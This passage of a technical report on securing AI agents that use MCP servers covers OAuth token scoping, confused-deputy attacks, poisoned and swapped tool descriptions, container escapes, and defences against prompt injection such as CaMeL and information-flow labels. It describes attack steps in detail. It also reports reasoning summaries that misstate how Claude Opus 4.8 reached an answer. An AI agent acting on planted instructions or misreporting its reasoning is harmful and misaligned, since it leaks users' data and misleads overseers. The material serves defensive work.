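Only revocation helps with blocks that are already public. A provider can stop accepting the key that sealed them, which makes them permanently unreadable but also cuts honest customers off from their old reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers who prove that a session was theirs can have its old blocks resealed. Anthropic already has a narrower form of revocation, in which its newer models can ignore blocks from accounts that are no longer in good standing.

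Deleting reasoning after each turn is the simplest of these measures, and some models offer it as an option. It would probably do little harm to a chatbot that answers unrelated questions. An agent that works on one problem for hours would lose more, because it might have to rediscover why it had rejected an approach. Neither this deletion nor any form of encryption stops EchoCoT, which succeeds before the turn ends.

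### Whether to hide reasoning at all

Providers have a commercial interest in hiding reasoning, but Anthropic also cites safety. It argues that a model distilled from Claude can acquire abilities useful for cyberattacks or weapons development without the safeguards against their misuse. This argument is serious, but it would be stronger if hiding the reasoning prevented distillation.

Hidden reasoning also lets a model think about a dangerous subject without showing those thoughts to the user. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its decoded reasoning covered how thieves steal cars. If customers could read all of the reasoning, the provider would be under pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it less useful for monitoring.

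Customers can't see what the blocks contain about them. The developers who published the passwords had no way to find them, and a victim who resumes a poisoned session can't inspect it. The companies hid the reasoning to protect their own secrets, but until August strangers could read customers' secrets in it.

Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning. On one mathematics competition problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a step-by-step geometric solution, but the decoded text began by identifying the problem as a known one and giving the correct answer, before any calculation. Panfilov and colleagues saw many such mismatches, but they give no rate, and their evidence depends on accurate decoding. Customers who use summaries to judge how an agent reached a decision should still be wary of them.

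The researchers also argue that more people would notice problems if they could read the reasoning. Outsiders now mostly have to study open models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can use the full reasoning of the company's open-weight models, and says the company's hosted models will not offer this for now. Findings from open models may not carry over to the stronger models that companies use.

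Much of the disagreement is about two different needs. A safety researcher who wants to know how a model reasons needs the full text. The pump company mainly needs to know whether a block contains a password, and a provider could tell it that without showing the rest. Panfilov and colleagues ask providers to at least disclose when personal information enters the hidden reasoning. They also suggest that providers consider not encrypting the reasoning of older models. A rival would gain less from that reasoning than from the reasoning of the newest models, and researchers could study models that many companies still use.

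## Separating users, servers and credentials

Some model providers now bind encrypted reasoning to the account or conversation that produced it, and this check works whatever the model does with the text. An MCP deployment can use ordinary code to enforce similar controls between customers, servers and agents. Most of these controls determine who may send a request or what a program can access. They limit the damage a poisoned description or hostile ticket can do, but few stop the model from reading such text.

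### Keeping customers apart inside one server

The firm that runs the ticket tracker can prevent misdirected replies by creating new server and transport objects for each request. Two customers' requests with the same number then never share a lookup table, which rules out the mix-up behind CVE-2026-25536. According to GCVE, the corrected TypeScript kit also cancels unfinished work when a connection closes. Without that cancellation, a slow search for one company could send progress reports after another company's transport had taken over.

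This separates only those two objects. One company can still receive another's tickets if the tracker's cache keys leave out the customer or a database query doesn't filter by customer. The tracker therefore needs the customer's identity, taken from the login, wherever it stores data.

The same rule protects state handles. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing state under a key that combines the user's identity with the handle. If a competitor presents the pump company's handle, the server looks for it under the competitor's identity and finds no entry.

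### A login on every request

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to a service without giving it their password. An authorisation server checks the user and issues the client an access token, which is a string. MCP requires the client to send this token in a header with every HTTP request, and never in the web address. The MCP server checks the token each time, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing that an earlier request succeeded.

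Checking permissions on every call adds very little delay. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), copying a file through MCP took about 2.3 milliseconds, and a simple access check added 0.1 milliseconds or less to each call.

Authorisation is still optional in MCP, and many operators do without it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

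A server's login can be flawed. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. Flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign itself up as a new client, affected 96.6% of them. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, as 46.0% of the OAuth servers did, so that figure doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. Dynamic registration still works for now, but the July 2026 specification deprecates it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

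A token can also limit what an agent may do, because its scopes list the permitted kinds of action. The security guide recommends starting with few scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. The research agent could start with permission to read tickets in the tracker, and would need a new approval before deleting one. However, if a server does not state which scopes a request needs, clients ask for every scope the server advertises.

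The US National Security Agency's advisory *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives an example of scopes that were too broad. Users of GitHub's MCP server granted access to all their repositories at once, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private content and publish it in a public repository.

### Tokens that work at one server only

Suppose the pump company's login system issues tokens for both the ticket tracker and the file store. If the file store also accepts tokens issued for the tracker, somebody who breaks into the tracker can take the company's token from an incoming request and use it to read contracts in the file store.

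To prevent this, a token should name its audience, the server that may accept it:

1. The client names the server when it requests a token.
2. The authorisation server records that name in the token.
3. The MCP server looks for its own name and rejects the token if it is missing.

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules require the client to name the MCP server a token is for, and the server to check that the token is for it. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that binding a token to a server in this way works only if the authorisation server supports it. If it doesn't, the MCP server has to verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient.

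The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. Suppose the tracker looks up deliveries through a courier's API. If it forwarded the pump company's token, the courier might wrongly assume the tracker had checked it, and the courier's logs would not show that the request came through the tracker. The tracker must instead get its own token from the courier's authorisation server.

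An audience check doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token at the server it was issued for, so the rules recommend tokens that expire quickly. The check also doesn't cover local servers, which take their credentials from the environment (the settings a program receives when it starts). If the assistant passes its entire environment to the unit converter, the converter also gets any keys stored there for other services. The host should therefore give each local server only the settings it needs.

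When a client deals with several authorisation servers, a malicious one may also trick it into handing over a login code from an honest one. Clients now have to compare the issuer named in the response with the one they expected, but authorisation servers don't yet have to include their name, and the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves it out.

### The confused deputy

An MCP server that connects its clients to another company's service can become a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own broad permissions to act for someone who has fewer. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 81 of the 119 servers made such connections.

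Suppose the tracker can add repair visits to its customers' online calendars. The calendar company knows the tracker by one fixed client ID, regardless of which program is using the tracker. An attacker can exploit this:

1. An employee of the pump company connects the tracker to their calendar. The calendar company stores a cookie in the employee's browser to record that they approved the tracker.
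2. The attacker registers a new client with the tracker and gives an address under the attacker's control for receiving login codes.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The employee clicks the link. Because of the cookie, the calendar company skips its consent page.
5. The tracker sends a code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access to the employee's calendar through the tracker.

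The employee's login and the tracker's ID are both genuine, but the employee never agreed to the attacker's client. The security guide therefore requires the tracker to show its own consent page for each new client before sending the browser to the calendar company. The page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the code. The tracker must also wait for the employee's approval before setting the cookie that marks the login as approved, or the attacker's link could bypass the page.

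This still depends on the employee reading the page, and the name on it may be misleading. A malicious program on the employee's own computer can present itself as a well-known client, so that the page shows the real client's name, and then receive the code at a local address.

### Why a valid login does not make text safe

Better logins don't help when the confused deputy is an AI agent. Suppose a customer signs in to the tracker with their own account and opens a ticket containing planted instructions. The research agent later requests the week's tickets with a valid token for the right server. The tracker creates fresh objects, confirms the pump company's identity and returns the correct tickets, including the customer's, to the correct client. Every check succeeds because the customer is allowed to write tickets and the agent is allowed to read them.

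If the instructions then lead the agent to open a contract, the file store receives a request with the pump company's credentials and has no reason to refuse it. Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation establishes whether they may make it. The text of a ticket can't make requests in ordinary software, but a language model can turn that text into a request that carries the employee's rights instead of the customer's. An access token doesn't record the text that led the model to make the call.

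The signatures that the NSA advisory recommends for sensitive MCP messages have the same limitation, because the planted instructions would be part of the signed text.

### Approved and pinned descriptions

The host has more control over text that a server supplies in advance. Someone can review each tool's name, description and schema, and the host can store a fingerprint of each approved version. Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it recomputes the fingerprints and withholds any tool that has changed until someone approves the new version. It should treat the server's instructions the same way, since they can enter the context too.

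The July 2026 specification makes pinning easier. According to Model Context Protocol, tool lists no longer vary between connections, and servers return them in a consistent order. A changed fingerprint is therefore more likely to mean that somebody changed a tool. Most changes will still be legitimate updates, and a reviewer who sees dozens of them may start approving them without reading them.

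The NSA advisory describes an attack that pinning could have interrupted. Researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after its second use with text that led the assistant to expose the user's messages.

Pinning does not help if the reviewer approves a poisoned description, or if the developer changes the server's code but not its description. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), an April survey of where MCP defences belong, uses such a case to argue for two lines of defence. A registry that lists servers can examine only what the developer submits, but harmful behaviour may appear only when the tool runs, so the host needs to monitor the tool while it runs. Pinning also does not cover tool results.

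### Gateways and separate contexts

A gateway is a single point through which a company's agents reach all their MCP servers. The company can use it to block unapproved tools, record calls and keep server credentials off employees' computers. But anyone who breaks into the gateway may get all those credentials. If the gateway logs in to the tracker with one account for everybody, the tracker can't tell employees apart, so binding handles to users no longer protects one employee from another.

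*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on 524 tasks, including 300 attacks. Four gateways give the agent every tool description at the start, and three let it look up tools when it needs them. With GPT-5.4, agents did about equally well on ordinary tasks with either kind, but indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often when agents looked tools up. Nearly all of the difference came from attacks planted in tools, presumably because a description the agent never loads can't influence it.

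The pump company would benefit less from this. The reporting agent needs the converter, so it would load the converter's description anyway. Giving an agent all the descriptions was also more efficient when there were few irrelevant tools, and the company has only three servers.

Running servers of different trust levels in separate conversations would provide stronger separation. The NSA advisory similarly recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The converter could run in its own small conversation, which receives "90 psi" and returns a number. A poisoned tool description there could not be used to steal a contract or misuse another server's tools, because neither would be present. If the host accepts only a number from that conversation, the description also cannot pass on instructions.

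*MCPHunt* (2026) illustrates the risk of a shared context. It connected one agent to eight servers, including a file system, a database, a long-term memory and a web browser, and examined how data spread between them. With GPT-5.4, the unsafe rate ranged from 19.0% to 26.7% in three risky environments and was 0% in harmless ones.

Many tasks require data to move between sources. A report that compares complaints with supplier contracts, for example, needs data from both. In Maloyan and Namiot's test, a complete block on data flow made many ordinary tasks fail. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* tested limits that accounted for what the agent had already read during a session. These limits prevented leaks of private files, but they also blocked a legitimate copy to a private location and an unrelated note after the agent had read sensitive data.

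### Sandboxes and network access

A sandbox can stop the unit converter from stealing files directly, because it restricts which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. The security guide recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal rights, and the NSA advisory names operating-system tools that can impose these restrictions, such as AppArmor and SELinux. The converter needs neither the network nor the company's documents, so the sandbox can block access to both.

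Sandboxes often fail because they are misconfigured. Shen and colleagues describe a server in a container, a common kind of sandbox, that writes a malicious script to a folder it shares with the host machine and then executes it. In another example, the server has access to the control socket of Docker, a popular program for running containers. It can use the socket to start a new container with access to the host's entire file system.

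Some servers need internet access, so the company has to filter their connections. *SNAS* (2026) describes a system in which a filter on the machine compares each outgoing packet's destination with the sandbox's policy, and a separate proxy then checks the traffic against a signed copy of the policy.

Approving a destination by name alone may allow too much, because a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes sandboxes for training AI models, with a proxy that blocks everything by default and can also check which page a program requests and whether it is reading or writing. These checks require decrypting encrypted connections, which exposes any secrets in them to the proxy.

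*Sandman* (2026), another account of training sandboxes, shows why operators should test these restrictions. All six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the network guard. Trying to connect from inside a sandbox would reveal such a mistake in seconds.

The company can restrict its own host, even though it can't sandbox the remote ticket tracker. During login, a client fetches web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server could supply an internal address, such as the one where a cloud provider's machines obtain their credentials. An outgoing proxy that refuses internal addresses would block the request. Shen and colleagues also describe a flaw in a client called mcp-remote, which executed commands hidden in a login address. The security guide therefore advises clients to accept only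 ordinary web addresses and never to open them through a command line.

### What to keep out of the logs

The NSA advisory recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. After an attack, such a log could show that the agent added an unknown address to a reply. But exact parameters can also include passwords, state handles and parts of contracts, and the advisory does not explain how to remove them. The company could reduce the risk in several ways:

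- Leave access tokens out and record which account made the call.
- Replace passwords and handles with a fingerprint computed with a secret key. Investigators can then see that two calls used the same value without learning it. An ordinary hash is too weak for a short password, because an attacker can try every possibility.
- Keep full parameters in a separate store that few people can read, and delete them after a set period.
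- Remove hidden reasoning, including encrypted blocks, from any log that leaves the orchestrator.

Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, particularly those without a recognisable format. If the company removes only the reasoning, any password that the agent repeats in its answer remains. Deleting readable reasoning also removes what may be the best evidence of why an agent made a harmful call.

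### The NSA's recommendations

The agency released its advisory on 20 May 2026, according to the NSA (2026) press release. It makes nine recommendations:

- Choose maintained MCP projects and review their code.
- Separate components and data by trust, and filter outgoing connections.
- Check every parameter against a schema, a sensible range and its intended use.
- Run tools in sandboxes with as few rights as possible.
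- Sign important messages and protect them against replay.
- Treat each tool's output as untrusted before another component uses it.
- Log tool calls and connect the logs to existing security monitoring.
- Keep an inventory of MCP servers and install security updates.
- Scan the company's network for open or unauthorised servers.

The advisory relies on the November 2025 specification, so its warnings about session hijacking apply mainly to servers that still use the old protocol. Most of its recommendations remain useful. Zhou and colleagues found an open customer database, which is a good argument for regular scans.

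The advisory recommends local servers for private data. This keeps the data away from outside firms but puts a third party's program on the company's machine, so it is only sensible with a good sandbox. The advisory also suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, but an attacker can avoid these by choosing other words.

### Where published defences are thin

Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned each of 49 attacks to the part of an MCP system that should stop it first. They then judged which of the attacks each of 13 products and research prototypes could address. The table gives the highest share of attacks that any one defence covers and the number of defences that cover at least one attack.

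| Layer | Highest coverage | Defences with any coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% (MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard) | 8 of 13 |
| Host application | 38% (MCP-Gateway) | 10 of 13 |
| Client and development kit | 36% (MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP) | 8 of 13 |
| Server and tool execution | 50% (MCP-Guardian, ToolHive) | 10 of 13 |
| Transport and network | 50% (MCP-Gateway) | 3 of 13 |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% (ToolHive) | 9 of 13 |

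These percentages reflect what each defence is designed to address. The researchers did not test how well the defences work, so ToolHive's 100% does not mean that it stops every attack through a registry.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues are most concerned about the transport layer, where they write that only MCP-Gateway offers any protection, although their own figures also give MCP-Guard and AIM-MCP 25% each. The gap in protection is probably smaller in practice, because the survey counts only defences made for MCP. For example, correctly configured HTTPS already prevents the interception of messages between client and server, one of the four attacks in this layer.

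The limited coverage of the host seems more serious. The host is the only component that handles text from every server, and it is where a company would pin descriptions, separate conversations and decide which credentials a local server receives. No defence in the survey covers more than 38% of the attacks at the host, so the pump company would have to combine several products or do some of the work itself.

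### The controls at the pump company

| Boundary | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and unit converter | Pinned description, separate conversation, sandbox without network access | Wrong conversions |
| Assistant and ticket tracker | Token for the tracker only, with narrow scopes | A break-in at the tracker exposes the tickets |
| Ticket writers and the company | Login for each customer | Planted instructions in a genuine ticket |
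| Pump company and the tracker's other customers | Fresh objects, login on every request, handles bound to users | Errors in the tracker's caches or database |
| Assistant and model provider | Bound reasoning blocks, cleaned logs | The provider still receives the whole context |
| Research agent and reporting agent | Different tools and credentials | Hostile text in the research agent's findings |

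The company can't set up the controls that separate the tracker's customers, because they are part of the software firm's code. It can ask the firm how those controls work, and it can test part of the answer by trying to use a handle from one of its own accounts in another. This test would reveal a missing ownership check, but it could easily miss a mix-up that happens only when two customers send requests at the same moment.

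## Limiting what planted text can make an agent do

The pump company's research agent has to read customers' tickets, so sooner or later it will read one that someone wrote to mislead it. Logins, sandboxes and pinned descriptions don't prevent this. The company can choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore planted instructions, scan incoming text for them, or restrict the agent's actions regardless of the model's output. Training and scanning make attacks succeed less often. Restrictions can rule out some attacks, but they also stop the agent from finishing some legitimate work.

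### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Some developers have made their models more resistant to prompt injection. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the report, says adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

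These rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered that figure only to 57.1%.

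Independent tests also show low rates for some recent models, such as the 0.4% that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Claude Fable 5. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, GPT-6.1 Sol read planted text in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted what the attacker wanted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted it in 4 of 17 sessions with one kind of planted text and no added controls. In a follow-up on three other models, an automated attacker rewrote each failed attack once, and the models did not attempt what the attacker wanted in any of the 209 conclusive cases. A determined attacker, though, would try many more rewrites.

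### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

Even a 1% success rate becomes a high risk over many attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. A customer can open 100 tickets at almost no cost.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If the attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had been independent, a 17.8% success rate would have given the attacker a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some test scenarios and failed every time in others. The 63% may therefore overstate the chance of success for an attacker who sends the same ticket a hundred times, and understate it for one who learns from each failure.

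Most test sets don't account for attackers adapting to a defence, because they contain attacks written before the defence existed, which the model may also have been trained on. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, concluded that such tests overstate protection. They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Those results come from older models and don't predict the rate for Fable 5, but the problem with fixed tests remains. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large adaptive test in which attackers had some success against every leading model.

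A company comparing models should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they changed the attack after each failure, and what kind of task the agent was doing.

### Detecting planted text

A detector is a program or second model that examines text before the agent reads it and blocks, flags or removes suspicious passages. Some detectors also take the user's request into account so they can remove instructions unrelated to it.

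Tickets are difficult for detectors because they legitimately contain requests. A customer may ask the company to send a new seal to a certain address. The detector has to judge whether the agent should act on this, and the agent's own model sometimes gets much the same judgement wrong. False alarms also take up employees' time. If the company receives 1,000 tickets a week and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, an employee has to check about ten harmless tickets every week to find an attack that may come once a year.

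*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* measured this trade-off on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. With checks that only gave warnings, 11 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 24 tasks. When a scanner could block suspicious tool descriptions, 9 attacks succeeded and the agent could still complete 23 tasks. With a filter that blocked suspicious content, 9 attacks also succeeded, and the agent completed 22 tasks. Such filters can reject harmless discussions of security or ordinary contact details, which are common in tickets.

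A detector is still useful as an alarm, because it may reveal that someone is trying to attack the company even if it misses the attack that succeeds. But the company shouldn't give an agent dangerous permissions on the assumption that the detector will catch every attack.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control restricts actions according to where data came from and who may see it. The host enforces the restrictions in ordinary code, so they hold even if the model believes everything in the ticket. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a typical version:

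1. The host labels each piece of data when it arrives. The label records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data.
2. The host carries the labels through every operation. If a model combines several texts, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result.
3. Before each tool call, the host compares the labels with the tool's policy. It blocks a call that breaks the policy or asks a person about it.

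The pump company might use these labels:

| Text | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Yes | Staff |
| Customer's ticket | No | Staff and that customer |
| Supplier's contract | Yes | Staff |
| Summary of the ticket and the contract | No | Staff |

The label in the last row follows from the two above it. With ⊔ for the operation that combines labels:

label(summary) = label(ticket) ⊔ label(contract) = (untrusted, {staff, customer} ∩ {staff}) = (untrusted, {staff})

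Suppose a ticket contains an instruction to send the contract to an outside address, and the model follows it and writes the call. Kolluri and colleagues' policies let a tool send data only if trusted text alone led to the call or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. Here the address came from an untrusted ticket, and its owner isn't allowed to read the contract. The host therefore refuses the call, however convincing the ticket was.

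The same policies would let the agent send the contract to a colleague after reading the ticket, which could be a nuisance but wouldn't reveal the contract to an outsider. An employee could also have the agent send the contract to the company's outside lawyer, provided the agent had not yet read any tickets. If it had, the host would block this reasonable request, because it can't determine which words in the context led the model to write the call.

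The labels also have to be right. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a tool could store part of a contract and return it in reply to a later, harmless question, so a label based only on the later call would be wrong. If a tool remembers earlier calls, the host has to treat each reply as possibly containing anything the tool has received before.

### CaMeL and the cost of planning in advance

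If one model does everything, its first ticket makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program. A quarantined model reads the tickets but can't use tools. A program for the weekly report might look like this:

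```python
tickets = search_tickets(product="new pump", days=7)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these complaints", tickets)
save_report(summary, folder="Reports")
```

An interpreter runs the program and stores the tickets in a variable without ever passing their contents to the planning model. A planted instruction can distort the summary, but it can't add a line that opens a contract. The interpreter also tracks which data each value came from and checks each tool call against the security policies before running it.

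The planning model has to commit to a plan before it has seen any data, so it handles unexpected data poorly. Kolluri and colleagues report that systems of this kind reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a related system that checks many policies before the program runs, attributes some of this loss to programs that didn't do what the user had asked. This caused failures under both CaMeLoT and CaMeL in 22 of the 97 tasks.

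Policies can reduce task completion even more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as without the checks. With the checks off, most attacks still failed. On one model, only 3 of 141 attempts succeeded in the cases where the planned program gave the attacker a realistic opening. Separating the planner from the data therefore provided most of the protection in these tests.

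Programs also become long and complicated when the agent's surroundings are less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The average program had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks, because the planning model had to prepare for many things that might appear on the screen.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program changes a public "yes" to "no" only if a contract's price is below some limit. CaMeL marks the value as private when it makes the change. If the price is above the limit, the value stays "yes" and public, so anyone who sees it learns that the price isn't below the limit. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's retry mechanism could reveal a secret one bit at a time, because each blocked attempt leaks information.

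Their own system, RANDORI, has computer-checked proofs that its label tracking closes gaps like the one in the price example. RANDORI also lets the planning model endorse particular untrusted data, or mark it as safe to act on. On the banking tasks, RANDORI completed about as many ordinary runs as CaMeL did without policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file that the attacker had changed.

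Information-flow control can't solve that last problem without forbidding the task. If an employee tells the assistant to follow a test procedure in a document, anyone who can edit the document can influence what the assistant does. The company has to control who can edit such documents or limit what the assistant may do when it follows them.

### Systems for MCP servers

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, and its planning model reads them. This is reasonable if the company wrote its own tools, but over MCP the descriptions may come from strangers. A poisoned description from the unit converter could therefore change the plan, so the company would need to review and pin descriptions even if it used CaMeL.

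Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed PACE, a system for agents that do read such text while planning. They argue that reviewing a tool in advance may not be enough. Two email tools can have identical code, while the description of one tells the model to copy a password into each message, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs, when the host knows the actual inputs. It compares the call's effects with permissions that come only from the user's request, so a tool description can't expand those permissions.

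In tests on eight benchmarks with three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most three points. An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets outside the user's permissions, although a sample of 30 can't rule out a true success rate of almost 10%. The tested version could restore calls that one of its checks had blocked, so the stricter version's formal guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

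ChainCaps is a proxy that sits between an agent and its MCP servers, neither of which needs any changes. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach a budget to every value, which is the set of places the value may still go. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the budget of the result is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's results may have. For example, a ticket may go into the company's reports or into a reply to the customer, while a contract may go only into reports. A summary of both may then go only into reports. Summarising or reformatting text never gives it new destinations.

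The researchers tested 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each three times:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

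Most of the remaining attacks involved actions that the proxy couldn't fully see, such as writing a script that ran later.

These results depend on accurate manifests, the files that state where each tool's data comes from and where it may go. In a separate test, expert manifests blocked all attacks without stopping any ordinary tasks. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive ones blocked 27.3%, and with them the agent completed half of its ordinary tasks. The pump company would have to write these files carefully for all three servers and check them after every update.

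*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* tested ChainCaps on real MCP servers, with less favourable results. ChainCaps stopped correctly labelled secrets from reaching forbidden places, but let secrets through when their labels were missing or wrong. Like the session limits in the same study, it also refused three of five legitimate jobs. In all three, the agent had already read a secret. The ordinary tasks in Jiang and colleagues' study evidently included fewer such jobs.

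The same tests included an alternative that completed all five jobs. The host gave the agent an identifier instead of the secret text, and the agent could pass the identifier to an approved destination without reading the contents. This blocked the same leaks of labelled files, but it couldn't stop an agent that already knew the secret from typing it into a call. The method would suit the pump company when an employee wants to forward a contract, but not when the research agent has to read the contract to compare it with a complaint.

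### Carrying labels between agents

Labels have to stay attached to text when one agent passes work to another. Otherwise text from a ticket can turn into a trusted instruction from the orchestrator, as it did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration of boundary laundering. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. For example, the orchestrator could tell the reporting agent to add the research findings to the report, but it would have to pass the findings as a variable. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the variables' contents.

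Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. On another benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by about 25 percentage points on average but only about 14 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Nearly all of this loss also occurred when each agent used CaMeL separately.

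The researchers ran these tests without policies on data, so planted text could still change the contents of a planned action, although it couldn't add new actions. If the plan takes a recipient's address from a ticket, for instance, only a data policy would prevent the agent from sending a contract to an address planted in that ticket.

Restrictions also tend to accumulate as agents share their work, a problem known as label creep. Once an agent has seen something private, everything it passes on may count as private too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced private data or came after an agent had received it. With five working agents and a job of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing all communication through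 an orchestrator increased this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between agents.

Direct links keep private data away from agents that don't need it, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. The pump company could do this by letting only one agent read contracts. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so a long-running system needs a way to relax labels safely.

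Some systems rely partly on a language model to decide what an agent may do. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses fixed rules to track data across agents, but a model identifies the purpose of messages and reconstructs some of the context. The same task can therefore lead to different decisions on different runs, which makes the protection harder to test.

### Asking a person

When a host can't tell whether an action is safe, it can ask the user. Many agents ask before almost every action that changes something. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code, which runs read-only tools automatically but asks about others. A host with information-flow control can ask only about calls that break a policy. On AgentDojo, this reduced approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, plans its actions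 to avoid breaking the policies, and reduced approvals by up to a factor of 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose a supplier emails the pump company a list of ten parts to reorder. The employee could endorse the email once or approve ten separate orders. A single endorsement is quicker, but it extends the employee's authority to everything in the email, so one careless decision could allow ten harmful actions. Endorsement therefore makes most sense for short texts that the employee can read in full.

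The information the host shows the employee matters as much as how often it asks for approval. The host could show every value in full, which several clients fail to do. If it tracks labels, it could also say that the recipient's address came from a customer's ticket. This would give the employee a concrete reason to stop, whereas employees would soon get used to a general warning about risk.

There is little evidence on how well people make these decisions. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* compared two scripted users. One approved every request, and 11 of 18 attacks succeeded. The other declined all high-risk requests, which reduced successful attacks to 3 but cut completed legitimate tasks from 24 of 25 to 14. Real employees would presumably fall between the two. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve the calls in successful jobs, all of which were harmless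 in their tests. Neither study measured how often a real person notices a harmful call.

The company can rely less on employees' attention if an approval can't override a missing permission. In the stricter systems in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, every call needs a permission, and some also need an approval. If the agent doesn't have permission to send contracts to outsiders, it can't send one even when an employee clicks "yes" without reading the request.

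### Which controls protect hidden reasoning

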